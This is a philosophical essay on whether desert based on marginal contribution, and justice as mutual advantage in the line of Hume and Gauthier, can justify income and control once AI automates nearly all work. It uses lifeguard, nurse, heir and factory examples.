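The assembler could reply that the others depend on her too. In *You Didn’t Earn That*, Behrle explains when this reply works by comparing two economies. The first has two workers, and neither can produce anything valuable without the other. Each worker's marginal product is therefore the whole output, so paying them by marginal product splits it equally. In the second economy, one worker depends on a large group in which no single member matters much. Her marginal product is still the whole output, while each group member's is almost zero, so she takes nearly everything. Yet she needs the group just as much as each worker in the first economy needs the other.

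Behrle thinks real economies resemble the second one. The people who maintain the roads make everyone else far more productive, but adding or removing one road worker makes little difference. An additional worker can even reduce the marginal products of colleagues. In the workshop with one owner, adding a fourth worker lowers the marginal product of each of the other three from 15 to 5.

In *Defending the One Percent*, Mankiw (2013) accepts that even the rich would be much worse off without government infrastructure, but says that this infrastructure should count at its marginal value, like other inputs. Behrle disputes this because work that people can do only together has a large total value but a small marginal value.

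### How a defender could answer Behrle

One answer is to divide the output in proportion to the small differences individuals make to the collective work. Suppose 99 of the builders each made a difference of 0.001 percent to the house's effect and the last made a difference of 0.1 percent. These differences total less than 0.2 percent, but a proportional rule would give the last builder about half of the output. Behrle reasonably objects that such tiny differences can't justify so large a share.

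Another approach is to use the Shapley value, which also counts what people would add to smaller groups. Behrle asks what a financial analyst would add as the first person in the economy, and considers the question meaningless because her job couldn't exist there. A defender could say she would add nothing at that stage. But counting those zeros would tend to reduce the shares of highly specialized workers, so the Shapley value is unlikely to justify their high pay.

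A third reply is that a scattered group such as "the truckers" is not an agent and so can't deserve anything. Behrle imagines a highly paid worker telling low-paid workers that he depends on their work, but that they can't take credit for it because they do it together. That sounds wrong, and people blame individual polluters for damage that only many polluters could cause.

Behrle argues against using contribution to justify large inequalities between workers, but he leaves open a version of the principle of reward for contribution that also credits collective work. The most promising reply for someone who believes in that principle is to adopt this version and accept a much more equal distribution.

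Behrle's more generous principle widens workers' claims today, but under full automation it would give little to the people machines had replaced. The truckers and the electricity workers share the credit for other people's output because that output would be worth nothing without them. Once machines could drive every truck and run every power station, no group of workers would be necessary in that way.

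### Lifeguards and nurses

Two lifeguards, Ana and Ben, are on duty when a swimmer gets into trouble. Either could bring him in alone. Ana is closer, so she goes while Ben watches the rest of the beach. If Ana had been absent, Ben would have saved the swimmer, so her marginal contribution to the rescue is zero. Ben's is also zero, so neither gets any credit if credit is measured by marginal contribution. The Shapley value would give each of them half the credit, or a third if a capable robot were also on the beach, so Ben would get as much as Ana even though only she made the rescue.

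If Ana had been alone on the beach, the same swim would have saved someone nobody else could have reached. It's hard to see why she would deserve less because Ben happened to be there.

A defender might measure contributions before anyone gets into trouble. Suppose each lifeguard has a 10 percent chance of missing a struggling swimmer, independently of the other. Ana alone would save 90 percent of swimmers, and the two together would save 99 percent, so Ana's expected contribution with Ben on duty is 9 percentage points. This measure gives Ana more than zero and gives Ben some credit for keeping watch, but his presence still cuts her contribution from 90 points to 9.

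Philosophers who study causation call this kind of case preemption, because one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Behrle mentions a solution by David Lewis, which traces the dependence step by step. Once Ana has reached the swimmer and Ben is still in his chair, it is too late for Ben to help, so from then on the rescue depends on her. Behrle answers the objection that truckers are replaceable in the same way, by saying that at some moment it will be too late to replace them. This could give credit even to a trucker who worked alongside capable machines, but only for work she did. Marginal product leaves out that work, because it measures only the difference between the final outcomes with and without her.

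In the second case, two nurses do identical work in different towns. Each provides care worth $80,000 a year, and patients don't mind whether a person or a machine provides it. The first town has nobody else who could do the job. The second town has a robot that could nurse just as well but currently sweeps the streets, which is worth $5,000 a year. If the first nurse left, her town would lose $80,000 a year. If the second left, her town would move the robot to the clinic and lose only the $5,000 of sweeping, so her marginal product is a sixteenth of the first nurse's. It fell by $75,000 when the robot arrived, even though her patients got the same care as before.

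Behrle's two conditions make this result look even stranger. The town already owns the robot, so moving it to the clinic counts as rearranging equipment. If a rental company across the road owned it, bringing it in would arguably count as finding a new replacement, and the nurse's marginal product would be $80,000 again. But who owns the robot surely doesn't affect what she deserves. Restrepo's model avoids this dependence on ownership by counting all the compute in the economy, but then a capable machine anywhere can lower her contribution.

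The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person. Hurka's *Desert* (2014) sets out this view and then responds to it. If Scheffler is right, the two nurses deserve the same. Mulligan's condition that desert must be about the deserving person supports the same conclusion. Behrle's objection doesn't apply directly, because the robot is not another worker whose credit the nurse might be taking. The objection here is that her marginal product changed even though nothing about her did.

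A defender could say that the second nurse does contribute less, because her town would hardly miss her, and could advise her to move to a town without a robot. That is good advice, and Sen considered marginal products useful for such decisions. But a reason to move doesn't show that she deserves a sixteenth as much for staying.

The law can also change her marginal product. If the second town allowed only people to work as nurses, her marginal product would return to $80,000. She couldn't cite that figure as evidence that the law was fair, because the law produced it. Bruenig (2013) makes this objection to Mankiw more generally in *A circularity in Just Deserts*, arguing that people's contributions depend on the economic institutions already in place, so they can't be used to justify those institutions.

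### Effort and actual production as alternatives

Effort and actual production are the obvious alternatives to difference-making as grounds of desert. Actual production is the work a person did, regardless of what would have happened without her.

| Person | Difference made | Effort | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, alone on the beach | A life | One hard swim | One rescue |
| Ana, with Ben on duty | None | One hard swim | One rescue |
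| Nurse, no robot in town | $80,000 | A year's work | A year's care |
| Nurse, capable robot in town | $5,000 | A year's work | A year's care |
| Former worker whom machines have replaced | None | None | None |

Both alternatives give the answer that most people would probably expect for Ana and the nurses. But effort is a flawed measure, because it doesn't depend on whether the work does anyone any good. Someone who spends all day digging holes and filling them in again has worked hard, and a clumsy nurse may put more effort into a bandage than a skilled one. Defenders of contribution are right that benefit to others should count for something.

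Basing desert on actual production takes account of the benefit, but it brings back Sen's problem of telling who produced what. It's fairly clear who pulled the swimmer out of the water and who changed a patient's bandages, but in a factory it may not be clear at all who produced what. Bruenig (2014), in *Desert Theory, Rehashed*, considers it impossible to separate individual contributions in any joint venture. That is too strong a claim about the lifeguards, but it may be right about a car plant. Napoletano, in *Desert or dignity?*, challenges the whole search for a ground of desert, arguing that income from employment is not the kind of thing people can deserve.

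The choice between these grounds affects the first premise of the reductio. Suppose that machines able to do everything stand idle while people do all the work, which would already count as full automation. The people's group contribution is zero because the machines could take over at once, but the people actually produce everything. If desert depends on the difference people make, cheap and capable machines can end people's claims even if they are never used. If desert depends on actual production, people keep their claims until the machines take over the work or greatly outproduce them.

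This protects the nurse from the mere existence of the robot. It doesn't protect her share if machines elsewhere multiply the economy's output by a thousand, because her year of care will then be a much smaller part of the total. It also does nothing for someone who no longer has a job. A defender of effort could try to count that person's willingness to work, but that would reward work the person never did, which is hard to describe as reward for contribution.

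## Whether owning or building AI counts as contributing

A factory that runs without workers still produces goods, and anyone applying a contribution principle has to decide whose contribution they are. Its former workers can't claim to have made them. The owners might claim the goods because they supply the machines, and the engineers because they built the AI systems. Conceivably, the AI systems also have a claim of their own.

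### Friedman's formula

The economist Milton Friedman stated the owners' claim in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that the principle that would directly justify incomes in a free market is "To each according to what he and the instruments he owns produces." Under this principle, the owner in case B counts as producing the 1,000 that her machines produce.

When Friedman wrote, roughly a fifth of American income came from property, so the words "and the instruments he owns" in his formula applied to little of most people's income. Under full automation with abundant compute, nearly all income would come from property, and the formula would justify incomes almost entirely by what people own.

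Friedman found it hard to justify either accepting or rejecting the formula, and concluded that it "cannot in and of itself be regarded as an ethical principle." He illustrated the difficulty with four castaways, each on his own island, one fertile and three nearly barren. Many readers will feel that the three may force the lucky one to share. But if one of four friends finds a $20 bill on the pavement, most readers will deny that the other three may take a share by force. Friedman treated the two situations as the same, but they differ in one important way, since the friends can live without the $20 and the three castaways can hardly feed themselves. The workers in case B are in the same position as those three castaways.

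Friedman preferred to defend payment according to product by its effects. If people receive the whole of what they add, they have a reason to put their labor and property to the most productive use without being compelled. He doubted that compulsion could replace this incentive, because a government can move objects around but can hardly force people to do their best. This is a good reason to pay people for work, but a weaker reason to pay the owner of a data center, because the data center won't work less hard if its owner is paid less. The owner may still need some return as a reason to save and invest.

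### Supplying capital and producing

The philosopher David Schweickart denies that supplying capital is a kind of production. In *Interview with David Schweickart* (Williamson, 2005), he distinguishes the capitalist, who supplies capital, from the entrepreneur, who brings capital, labor and land together to make something people will buy. He thinks any healthy society needs entrepreneurs, but he calls supplying capital a passive function and thinks a society can do without private people who perform it.

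His alternative is a flat tax on firms' capital assets, which replaces interest and dividends. The government passes the revenue to public banks, with each region normally receiving an equal amount per person, and the banks finance new investment. Entrepreneurs may still hire workers and keep the profits. When they leave the business, they must sell it to another entrepreneur or to the state, and may not keep shares or pass it to their heirs.

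A sale shows why Schweickart's distinction matters for desert. Suppose the owner in case B sells her machines at the end of Monday. They make the same goods on Tuesday as on Monday, and neither she nor the buyer does anything to them. Under Friedman's formula, the seller produced 1,000 on Monday and the buyer produces 1,000 on Tuesday. The machines do contribute to output, but the sale transferred only a legal right.

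In *The Principle of Merit and the capital-labour split* (2021), the philosopher Jeppe von Platz presents the general problem as a dilemma for those who defend capitalism on the ground that people who cooperate should receive shares that match their contributions. If they define contribution so that the division of income between capital and labor would arguably reflect it in a suitably idealized market, it is not a plausible standard of merit. If they choose a plausible standard instead, the division won't tend to reflect it.

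The midnight sale is an example of this dilemma. Marginal productivity measures what the machines add, and an ideal market would pay their owner that amount. An owner's actions are a better candidate for merit, but the market pays the buyer and the seller the same regardless of what either of them does.

### Ellerman on persons and tools

Ellerman (2017), in *On the Labor Theory of Property*, goes further and denies that a machine can be responsible for a product. A gun has causal effects in a murder, but a jury assigns all the guilt to the person who used it. Ellerman wants property law to treat production the same way. He argues that the people who work in a firm, including managers, deliberately use up materials and the services of machines to make goods, so they should owe for everything they use up and own everything they make.

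In Ellerman's notation, a firm's whole product is (Q, −K, −L), where Q is the goods, K the services of capital it uses up, and L the labor. The employer takes all of it, because she owns the goods and owes the bills for capital and labor. Employees own none of the goods, and their wages are one of the bills. Ellerman points out that employees have no legal share in the product, even though economists speak of labor's "share" of it.

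Ellerman (2025), in *Marginal Productivity Theory versus the Labor Theory of Property*, also denies that owning capital includes a right to what people make with it. He gives the example of a Detroit plant that made car bodies for Packard. Chrysler bought the plant in 1953 and leased it to Packard, which then had the right to run it and own its output. Whoever hires the other inputs becomes the firm, and the owner of a factory may be only one of the firm's suppliers.

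This argument is about control as well as income. If Ellerman is right, owning a data center does not by itself entitle anyone to decide what it is used for. But his rule would do little for the people machines had replaced, as a comparison with invented figures shows.

| Who is the firm | Goods owned | Owed for machines and materials | Owed in wages | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employer, before automation | 100 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
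| The workers, before automation | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| One supervisor, after automation | 1,000 | 990 | 0 | 10 |

Before automation, Ellerman's rule would raise what the workers receive from 50 to 70. After automation, many people could supervise the machines, so they would bid up the rent until it equaled nearly all the revenue. The owner would receive 990 as a landlord, and the supervisor would keep 10. The right to direct production would pass from one owner to one supervisor, and everybody else would still have no say.

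The comparison with crime also helps owners more than Ellerman allows. Someone who knowingly lends a gun for a murder is usually guilty too, although somebody else fires it. Lending a machine is also a deliberate act, so the lender might share responsibility for the goods made with it. Ellerman can't reply that the lender has already received rent, because he insists that a hired criminal remains responsible despite being paid. His argument shows that machines deserve nothing, but it leaves open whether the people who knowingly provide them deserve something.

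### Saving, risk and the choice of investments

Owners can argue that they do more than hold a legal right, because somebody had to consume less than they could have to finance the machines. Schweickart replies that a society can raise this money through taxes, without paying savers interest. "Why should people be bribed to do their duty?" he asks in his interview with Williamson.

His reply shows only that private savers are replaceable. The nurse was replaceable too, since the town had a capable robot, but she still cared for her patients for a year. Anyone who credits her even though the robot could have done the work should also credit a saver even though a tax could have raised the money. We then have to decide how much the saver did. A family that goes without a car for ten years to buy machines has given up a good deal, while an owner who receives $50 million a year and reinvests $45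 million has saved far more but may hardly notice the difference.

Owners also bear risk. Friedman compares many market incomes to lottery prizes, giving the example of someone who tries to become a movie actress instead of a civil servant. He argues that if people with equal resources choose to buy tickets, taking the prizes away afterwards denies them the gamble they wanted.

This is a good argument against complaints from people who could have taken the risk and chose not to. It doesn't apply to residents with no savings, who couldn't buy shares in the automated factory. Risk is also a doubtful measure of contribution, since a roulette player bears risk and produces nothing. An investor who bears risk does some good when the money makes a useful project possible, but the good comes from the project rather than from the risk.

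That leaves the choice of investments, which is the owners' best claim. A person who finances a vaccine factory when other investors are financing casinos has used judgment that benefits others. Schweickart would let her earn a large reward as an entrepreneur. But choosing investments is productive work, so full automation would include it. An investor competing with AI systems would be in the same position as a bookkeeper or a welder, and her choices would matter less as total output grew.

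### An heir who delegates every decision

Suppose Nora inherits a data center from her parents. An AI system rents out the computing power, negotiates the contracts, replaces old chips and decides how much of the profit to reinvest. It earns $50 million a year and sends her $5 million. She has never changed an instruction and doesn't know who her customers are.

Nora gets little credit under any of the three replies. Her parents did the original saving. A defender could say that she saves a little every day by not selling everything and spending the money, but she doesn't notice any sacrifice. She bears a risk that she didn't choose, and if she lost everything she would be where most people already are. The AI system makes all the investment decisions. Unlike the person who knowingly lends a gun, she has no idea what her machines are for.

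If Nora disappeared but the data center stayed, output would not change, whereas the economy would lose the data center's output if both disappeared. Friedman's formula credits Nora with this larger loss, which requires counting the data center as part of her.

Friedman answers critics of inheritance by arguing that someone born with a voice that audiences will pay to hear did no more to earn it than an heir did to earn a fortune. He adds that a parent can spend the same sum training a child as an accountant, setting the child up in business, or creating a trust fund. He sees no ethical basis for treating the resulting incomes differently.

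He is right that all these advantages come from luck. But the objection to Nora's claim is that she does nothing with the data center, however she came to own it. The singer and the accountant have to work for their income, while the owner of a trust fund receives money without working. Someone who bases desert on contribution therefore has a clear reason to treat these incomes differently, even if all three children were equally lucky.

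Friedman's other argument for inheritance is that it would be odd to let a man spend his fortune on riotous living but forbid him to give it to his children. This may justify Nora's parents in leaving her the data center, but it rests on their freedom to give, not on anything Nora contributes. It is also less convincing for control than for money, since a judge may leave her son her savings but not her seat on the court.

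Nora could be legally liable for damage the AI system causes without having done any of its work. One might argue, in Ellerman's way, that everything the system does is her act because she allowed it to run, much as a person who sets an automatic gun answers for its shots. The law might well make her pay for the damage, but it can have other good reasons to do so, such as making owners careful. Few people would admire her for a cure that the system discovered while she was on holiday.

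A defender can still say that Nora has a right to her income because she owns the data center and nobody acquired it unjustly. A society may have reasons to respect that claim, but it is based on her property and no longer on her contribution.

### The people who build AI

The engineers and researchers who build AI systems have a stronger claim than Nora, since they work. But AI research is productive work too, and AI systems may come to do it.

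Builders could hand most of their work to AI and still contribute a lot. If AI systems wrote nearly all of a company's code but would build the wrong things without its engineers, the project could lose nearly all its value when the engineers left. The engineers would be like the workers in the multiplicative economy, on whom all the output depended. Automation could even make builders more valuable for a while, like the people in Restrepo's model who do the last work machines can't do.

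That advantage would end if AI systems chose the research questions, ran the experiments and judged the results. A builder's work would then be worth only as much as the compute that could replace it. The reductio may therefore apply to the builders' present work as well as everyone else's. A builder could still point to past work, which raises the separate question of how long a contribution counts. She might also hold shares in the company, but that would give her the same kind of claim as Nora.

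### AI systems as contributors

Marginal contribution can be calculated for AI systems as well as for people. In the earlier example with 100 workers and 99,900 units of compute, removing all the workers reduces output by 0.1 percent, and removing all the compute reduces it by 99.9 percent. If making a difference to output is enough to deserve a reward, the AI systems deserve almost all of the reward.

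It isn't clear how to divide credit among AI systems. If a million copies of one model do the same work, each copy is as replaceable as a single worker in a large factory, and its marginal contribution is tiny. If the model counts as one contributor, its contribution is much larger, unless a rival model could take over. If all AI systems count as one contributor, they contribute nearly all the output. Individual and group contributions differ in the same way for people, but it is at least clear what counts as one person.

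Most theorists would say that a machine can't deserve anything, so they need a condition that the difference-making test lacks. Ellerman takes one from the law, where a person, unlike a thing, is someone to whom others can impute actions. He also cites the Austrian economist Friedrich von Wieser, who in 1889 called land and capital "dead tools in the hand of man" and wrote that only the laborer could receive moral credit for the harvest.

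A wrench isn't responsible for what it helps make, because it doesn't choose which bolt to turn. An AI system that plans a research project, notices a mistake and changes the plan is a harder case, and anyone who denies that it is responsible has to say what it lacks. If only legal persons can be responsible, the answer depends on the law, which could change. If responsibility requires the capacity to act for reasons, some AI systems might eventually qualify. Ellerman's argument would then entitle them to the product of their work, and his objection to renting human beings would also apply to renting them.

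A theorist could instead require that whoever deserves a reward be able to benefit from it. Giving money to a wrench is pointless because nothing can be good or bad for a wrench. If AI systems have no experiences or interests, this condition excludes them no matter how well they plan. If they do have interests, the theorist must either accept their claims or find another reason to reject them.

In *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, Nieswandt (2020) asks whether robots that could do any human task might need rights similar to ours, including a right to pay. The ability to do a task doesn't settle this, since a system might write an excellent legal brief without caring about anything. But someone who believes rewards should depend on contribution can't dismiss the question by saying that robots aren't people, because the principle as usually stated bases rewards on what someone adds and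 doesn't specify who can be a contributor.

Excluding AI systems as contributors would leave most of the output with no person who deserves it for having produced it, because the systems' contribution would not pass to human workers. A society would need some other principle to divide that output. Accepting the systems as contributors would be worse for most people. If contribution also determined control, the systems would have the largest claim to decide what they did, and nearly everyone would still have almost no claim.

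### Dividends, transfers and merit

A common proposal for an automated economy is to fund a universal basic income from what the machines produce. Nieswandt argues that those who make the usual case for it keep current ideas of merit. They assume that the owners of the robots are entitled to all the income the robots generate, and that other people may receive an income only because they can't work. On this view, a basic income drops the test of need only because almost everyone would pass it.

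Nieswandt distinguishes between income from work, income from capital and income from government payments. People who live on dividends and people who live on welfare both live off the work of others, yet the public treats them very differently. Nieswandt attributes this to people seeing a dividend as something its owner merits, because a property right backs it, and a welfare payment as charity.

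Nieswandt's example is a shoe factory where 100 workers each stitch 20 pairs in a shift. The owner buys 100 robots that do most of the stitching, the workers add the final touches, and production doubles from 2,000 pairs a day to 4,000. If wages stay the same, the owner receives the whole gain until competitors buy the same robots and prices fall. Nieswandt notes that one could think the people who work with the robots deserve part of the gain too. She argues only that the case for a basic income takes the present arrangement for granted, not that the arrangement is unjust.

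She also doubts that machines will make most work unnecessary, because firms in competitive markets tend to use new machines to produce more instead of employing fewer people. That reasoning fits the shoe factory as long as each robot needs a worker for the final touches, but it is little guide to what happens when machines can add those too. Nieswandt called such machines speculative in 2020 and cited a consensus that AI would stay limited to narrow, repetitive tasks. AI systems have since gone well beyond such tasks.

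Today, as in her comparison, a shareholder and a welfare recipient both depend on other people's work. If machines did all the work, Nora's $5 million and her neighbor's basic income would both come from what machines produced, and neither of them would have worked for it. The difference would be that the law made Nora the owner. Friedman himself wrote that property rights are matters of law and social convention, and that incomes under his formula may depend markedly on which property rules a society adopts.

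## People who add nothing, and justice as mutual advantage

If property rights are social conventions, people need some reason to accept the ones they live under. According to a family of theories called justice as mutual advantage, or contractarianism, rules of justice are terms that self-interested people accept because each does better with the rules than without them. For example, two fishermen leave each other's nets alone because both catch more fish that way than if they spent their nights on guard.

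Justice as mutual advantage has long had trouble with people who cannot take part in production, such as some people with severe disabilities. If they have nothing to offer, nobody gains by agreeing to terms with them. Full automation could put most people in that position, so a reply to the problem would have to work for a large majority and not only a small minority.

### Hume's weak creatures

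In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume argued that rules of justice exist because they are useful, and that they stop binding people when they lose their use, as between armies at war. He then imagined a rational species that lived among people but was so weak in body and mind that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment." Hume thought common humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it.

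Annette Baier's *Hume on Resentment* points out that such creatures could follow orders and resent their inferior status, but would still be neither parties to the conventions of justice nor beneficiaries of them. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, reads the passage as making rough equality of power a condition of justice, so the creatures fall outside justice because they are weak, even though they can reason.

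Gentle treatment could be quite comfortable. The residents of the factory town might still get their monthly check, but they would have no right to it and no say over the factory.

This reasoning can be dangerous because the stronger side usually decides when the other side is too weak to count. Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority over "barbarous Indians" had tempted them to imagine themselves in such a position, and that they had then thrown off justice and even humanity.

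His theory does not clearly favor the owners, though, because he judged rules of property by their usefulness to the public. He admitted that unequal possessions take more satisfaction from the poor than they give to the rich. He opposed equal division partly because it would discourage hard work and leave everyone poor, and partly because enforcing it would take a tyrannical amount of supervision. If machines did all the work, the first objection would lose most of its force, but the second would remain, and AI could make the supervision much easier.

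### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), developed the most influential modern version of the theory. He wanted to show that accepting moral limits on pursuing one's own interest can be rational. Cooperation can make everyone better off, but each person can often gain more by cheating while the others keep their word. Gauthier argued that rational people would therefore adopt a disposition to keep agreements with others who share it.

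The agreement divides the cooperative surplus, which is what people can achieve together beyond what they would have without cooperating. Each person first claims the most they could get from it and then makes concessions. Gauthier measured a concession relative to what the person had at stake:

relative concession = (claim − amount received) / (claim − amount without an agreement)

His rule selects the outcome in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible. Suppose a singer could gain at most 100 from a joint concert and a pianist at most 60, and if one gives up a fraction of their maximum, the other can get that same fraction of theirs. The singer gets 50 and the pianist 30, so each concedes half. If either got more, the other would have to concede more than half. In the workshop before automation, where the union and the owner can divide the output however they like,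 the rule gives them 50 each, as Nash's solution does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, Gauthier later gave up the idea of a bargain but kept a similar rule, which compares each person's actual gain from cooperation with the most they could have gained. In case B, where the owner's machines make 1,000 without the workers, nobody can gain anything from cooperation. The comparison then requires dividing zero by zero, which is undefined.

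Gauthier also restricted what people may bring to the bargain. Under his proviso, adapted from John Locke, nobody may improve their own position by worsening someone else's. He counted a person's position as worsened if they fared worse than they would have in the other's absence. Suppose each of the four workers could have grown 5 on land that the owner fenced off for her machines. She would owe them 20 in total, out of an output of 1,000. She would owe nothing for their lost jobs, since they would not have had those jobs without her.

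Even this modest protection depends on the owner needing the workers' cooperation. Gauthier accepts the proviso because people won't willingly keep an agreement that starts from an unfair position. An owner who doesn't need the workers to keep any agreement doesn't have this reason to accept the proviso.

Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves some people out. He wrote that technology had once allowed more and more people to raise the average level of well-being, but that medicine now made it possible to transfer more and more to people who lower it. He said these people are not party to the moral relationships his theory supports. He was thinking mainly of people with severe disabilities, and made an exception for the elderly because they had earned their care through earlier work.

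By this test, the workers in case B are outsiders too. The average is 1,000 for the owner alone and 200 once the four workers share the output with her. Former workers might claim the exception for the elderly, but their children, who never had the chance to work, could not.

### The exclusion objection

Many critics think that a theory with this result cannot be a theory of justice. In a 1990 article, Allen Buchanan contrasted justice as reciprocity, which limits claims of justice to people who can contribute, with a view he called subject-centered justice. On the subject-centered view, people have basic rights because of their needs or capacities, whether or not those make them useful to anyone else.

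In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argued that social contract theories confuse the question of who makes the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. Even if only those able to bargain can write the rules, they can write them for others too. She based claims of justice on what people need to live with dignity. Her list of these needs includes health, bodily safety, and control over one's environment, which covers taking part in political decisions. Her theory therefore gives people a direct claim to some say over anything that governs their lives, as powerful AI systems would.

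Contractualism, despite the similar name, is another rival to contractarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as grounded on the equal moral status of persons, which it bases on their capacity for rational, autonomous agency. Critics such as Nussbaum object to this view because people with severe cognitive disabilities are a difficult case for it. It easily covers workers whom machines have replaced, since they can reason, make plans and keep promises as well as before.

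Those abilities don't help them under Gauthier's theory. Eggers explains in *Applied ethics* that modern contractarians mean a purely hypothetical agreement, so nobody is excluded for being unable to consent. A displaced welder could sign a contract, but she has nothing to offer that would give the owner a reason to make one with her.

Disability and displacement can also both result from a person's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) describes social models of disability, on which many of a person's limitations come from a mismatch with surroundings that other people designed. For example, a wheelchair user who can't enter a building with only stairs can enter it once it has a ramp. Similarly, the welder was able to contribute until her surroundings changed.

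In *The Morality of Inclusion* (1993), Buchanan argues that how a society organizes cooperation is itself a question of justice, because it affects who can contribute. Contractarians skip that question if they ask who has something to offer only after production has been automated.

Contractarians can answer that their rivals assume what most needs explaining. Contractualists start from equal moral status, and someone who cares only about their own interests may ask why that status should restrain them. Gauthier had an answer for such a person, at least where cooperation benefits them. He could also say that outsiders may still deserve kindness, though this is a better reason to give them income than to give them control.

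### Insurance against ending up with nothing

Other philosophers have tried to include people with disabilities without giving up mutual advantage. In a 2005 article that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, Lawrence Becker began with those who could work if they had suitable equipment or rehabilitation. Everyone gains when another person can contribute, so the gains can exceed the cost of helping them. Under full automation they rarely would, because a machine could do the work without the cost of training anyone.

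For people who cannot contribute even with help, Becker proposed social insurance that guarantees decent care to anyone who needs it. Healthy people have a selfish reason to join, because an accident or illness could disable them. But they would want lower premiums than people who are already disabled. The encyclopedia's objection is that equal premiums require people to agree before they know their own condition, and that a contractarian can hardly justify this requirement.

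Automation makes the problem much worse. Suppose that one of 100 people will own machines that make 1,000 units a year, and the rest will produce nothing. Before anyone knows who the owner will be, each person has a 1 percent chance of getting 1,000 units. Anyone who dislikes risk would agree at that point to share the output equally, because each person would then get 10 units for certain, which is the same amount on average.

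Once everyone knows who owns the machines, the same agreement costs the owner 990 a year. She might still fear losing them. If she thinks the chance of that is 1 percent a year, the promise of an income of 10 if she loses them is worth about 0.10 a year to her. Even if caution led her to pay ten times as much, the other 99 people would get about 0.01 each. She could also insure herself with other owners and leave everyone else out.

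Many people can already guess which side they will be on. Someone with no savings is unlikely to own a data center in 20 years, while the founders of AI companies can reasonably expect to own one. The insurance argument is therefore already weaker than the example suggests, though it is still stronger than it would be after full automation.

An agreement made in time might bind the owner later. If she has the disposition that Gauthier recommends, she will keep a promise that was worth making even after keeping it no longer benefits her. Many philosophers doubt that self-interest alone can produce such a disposition. Jean Hampton argued, in a criticism of Hobbes that also applies to later theories, that whatever kept people from cooperating before a contract would keep them from honoring it afterwards. The owner would need a very strong disposition to keep the agreement, since she could gain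 990 a year and lose nothing by breaking it.

The economist Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, calls for a new social contract with a basic income, higher taxes on AI capital, and public or cooperative ownership of AI. He warns that firms would otherwise run out of customers. If that harmed the owners as a group, they would have a selfish reason to agree to the contract. In Saint-Paul's model, however, owners lose more by giving their customers money than they gain in sales.

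### Contributors who care about others

Contributors may also insist on protection for those they love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example, based on work by Andrew Cohen, in which Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts duties toward his dog, Rosko. Rosko offers Jane nothing, but he gains moral standing through Bob. A disabled child could gain standing through a parent in the same way.

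Relying on contributors to protect the non-contributors they care about works best when most people contribute. In a society of 1,000 people with 900 contributors, each of the other 100 probably has several relatives or friends who will insist on their protection. If only ten people contribute and each insists on protecting 20 others, they cover at most 200, which leaves at least 790 with no contributor insisting on their protection.

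One generous owner could insist on protecting everybody. But the other owners might refuse, or demand large concessions for agreeing, since people who care about others are easier to exploit. Critics also object that this kind of standing depends entirely on what contributors happen to care about. And Rosko is protected without having any say in the agreement, so even if everyone were protected, most people would depend on others to look after their interests and would have no vote.

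People who look after others may have a claim of their own. Becker argued that all caregivers would belong to the bargaining group, because others benefit from what they do. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns, in *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, expect some care to remain human work even if machines do nearly everything else, because machines can feed and wash people but cannot give them genuine empathy. If so, many people would still contribute. But most would be caring for one another, and an owner would have a selfish reason to bargain only with those who cared for her or her family.

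### Wider ideas of cooperation

In *Justice through Trust*, Silvers and Francis (2005) argue that cooperation depends on trust as well as production. When people trust each other, they spend less on enforcing agreements. Someone who depends on care can contribute by putting aside the fear of neglect and helping to build trust.

A displaced majority could contribute a great deal by trusting the owners. Suppose the owners must spend 200 of their 1,000 on protection from a resentful public, but only 20 if people trust them. Trust is then worth 180 a year to them. If automated guards cut these costs to 2 without trust and 1 with it, trust is worth only 1. The argument therefore still works when the people who add nothing else are a majority, but it fails once enforcement is automated. It also implies that people must earn their place by trusting those who have power over them, whether or not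 that trust is wise.

Christie Hartley's 2009 account of contribution does not depend on saving anyone money. She argued that a society of mutual respect needs more from its members than output, and that people with serious cognitive disabilities can contribute by engaging with others in relationships. Nearly everyone whom machines replaced could do the same, no matter how many people that was.

This reply holds up, but it gives up part of the original theory. An owner who doesn't want a society of mutual respect gains nothing from its members' contributions. To include everyone, Hartley has to assume that people owe each other respect, which Gauthier hoped to derive from self-interest. Her idea of contribution also barely ranks people by how much they add, so it gives no reason for larger contributors to have a larger say.

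Contractarians see justice as mutual advantage, so they hold that it can be rationally grounded only when it benefits everyone it binds, as Cynthia Stark observes in *Contractarianism and cooperation*. In a 2007 paper, Stark looked for a way to include people with severe disabilities in John Rawls's theory. Rawls had people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, but he assumed that every citizen cooperates fully over a complete life. Stark proposed keeping this assumption when people decide how to divide income among contributors, but dropping it when they set a guaranteed minimum for everyone.

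Her proposal also survives, because people who don't know their own place cannot exploit the fact that others have nothing to offer. But Stark meant the minimum to cover exceptions. Under full automation, it would set nearly everyone's income, and the principle for contributors would apply to a handful of owners. The main question about distribution would become how high to set the minimum. To have a say over AI, people would have to rely on the equal political liberties that Rawls gave every citizen.

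### Why losing leverage can mean losing the claim

Mutual-advantage theories leave little room for a worker to lose her leverage but keep a moral claim, because both depend on what others gain from her cooperation. She loses both when machines reduce that gain to zero.

For Buchanan, Nussbaum and the contractualists, only her leverage has changed. They can say that the owner wrongs her by giving her nothing, even if nobody can stop the owner. Gauthier can't say this if the owner respected the proviso. This difference matters in practice because outsiders, such as judges, voters and foreign governments, may act on the belief that someone has been wronged.

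The philosopher Jan Narveson argues that we have reason to accept morality because other people can harm us and because we can gain by cooperating with them. People with severe disabilities can seldom threaten a society's stability, but a majority displaced by automation might. A follower of Hobbes, who thought that people accept government mainly to escape a violent life without it, would include this majority to keep the peace. Gauthier meant his proviso to exclude gains from coercion, so his theory should give them nothing for agreeing not to riot. They would therefore do better under Hobbes's version, at least until machines could contain a revolt.

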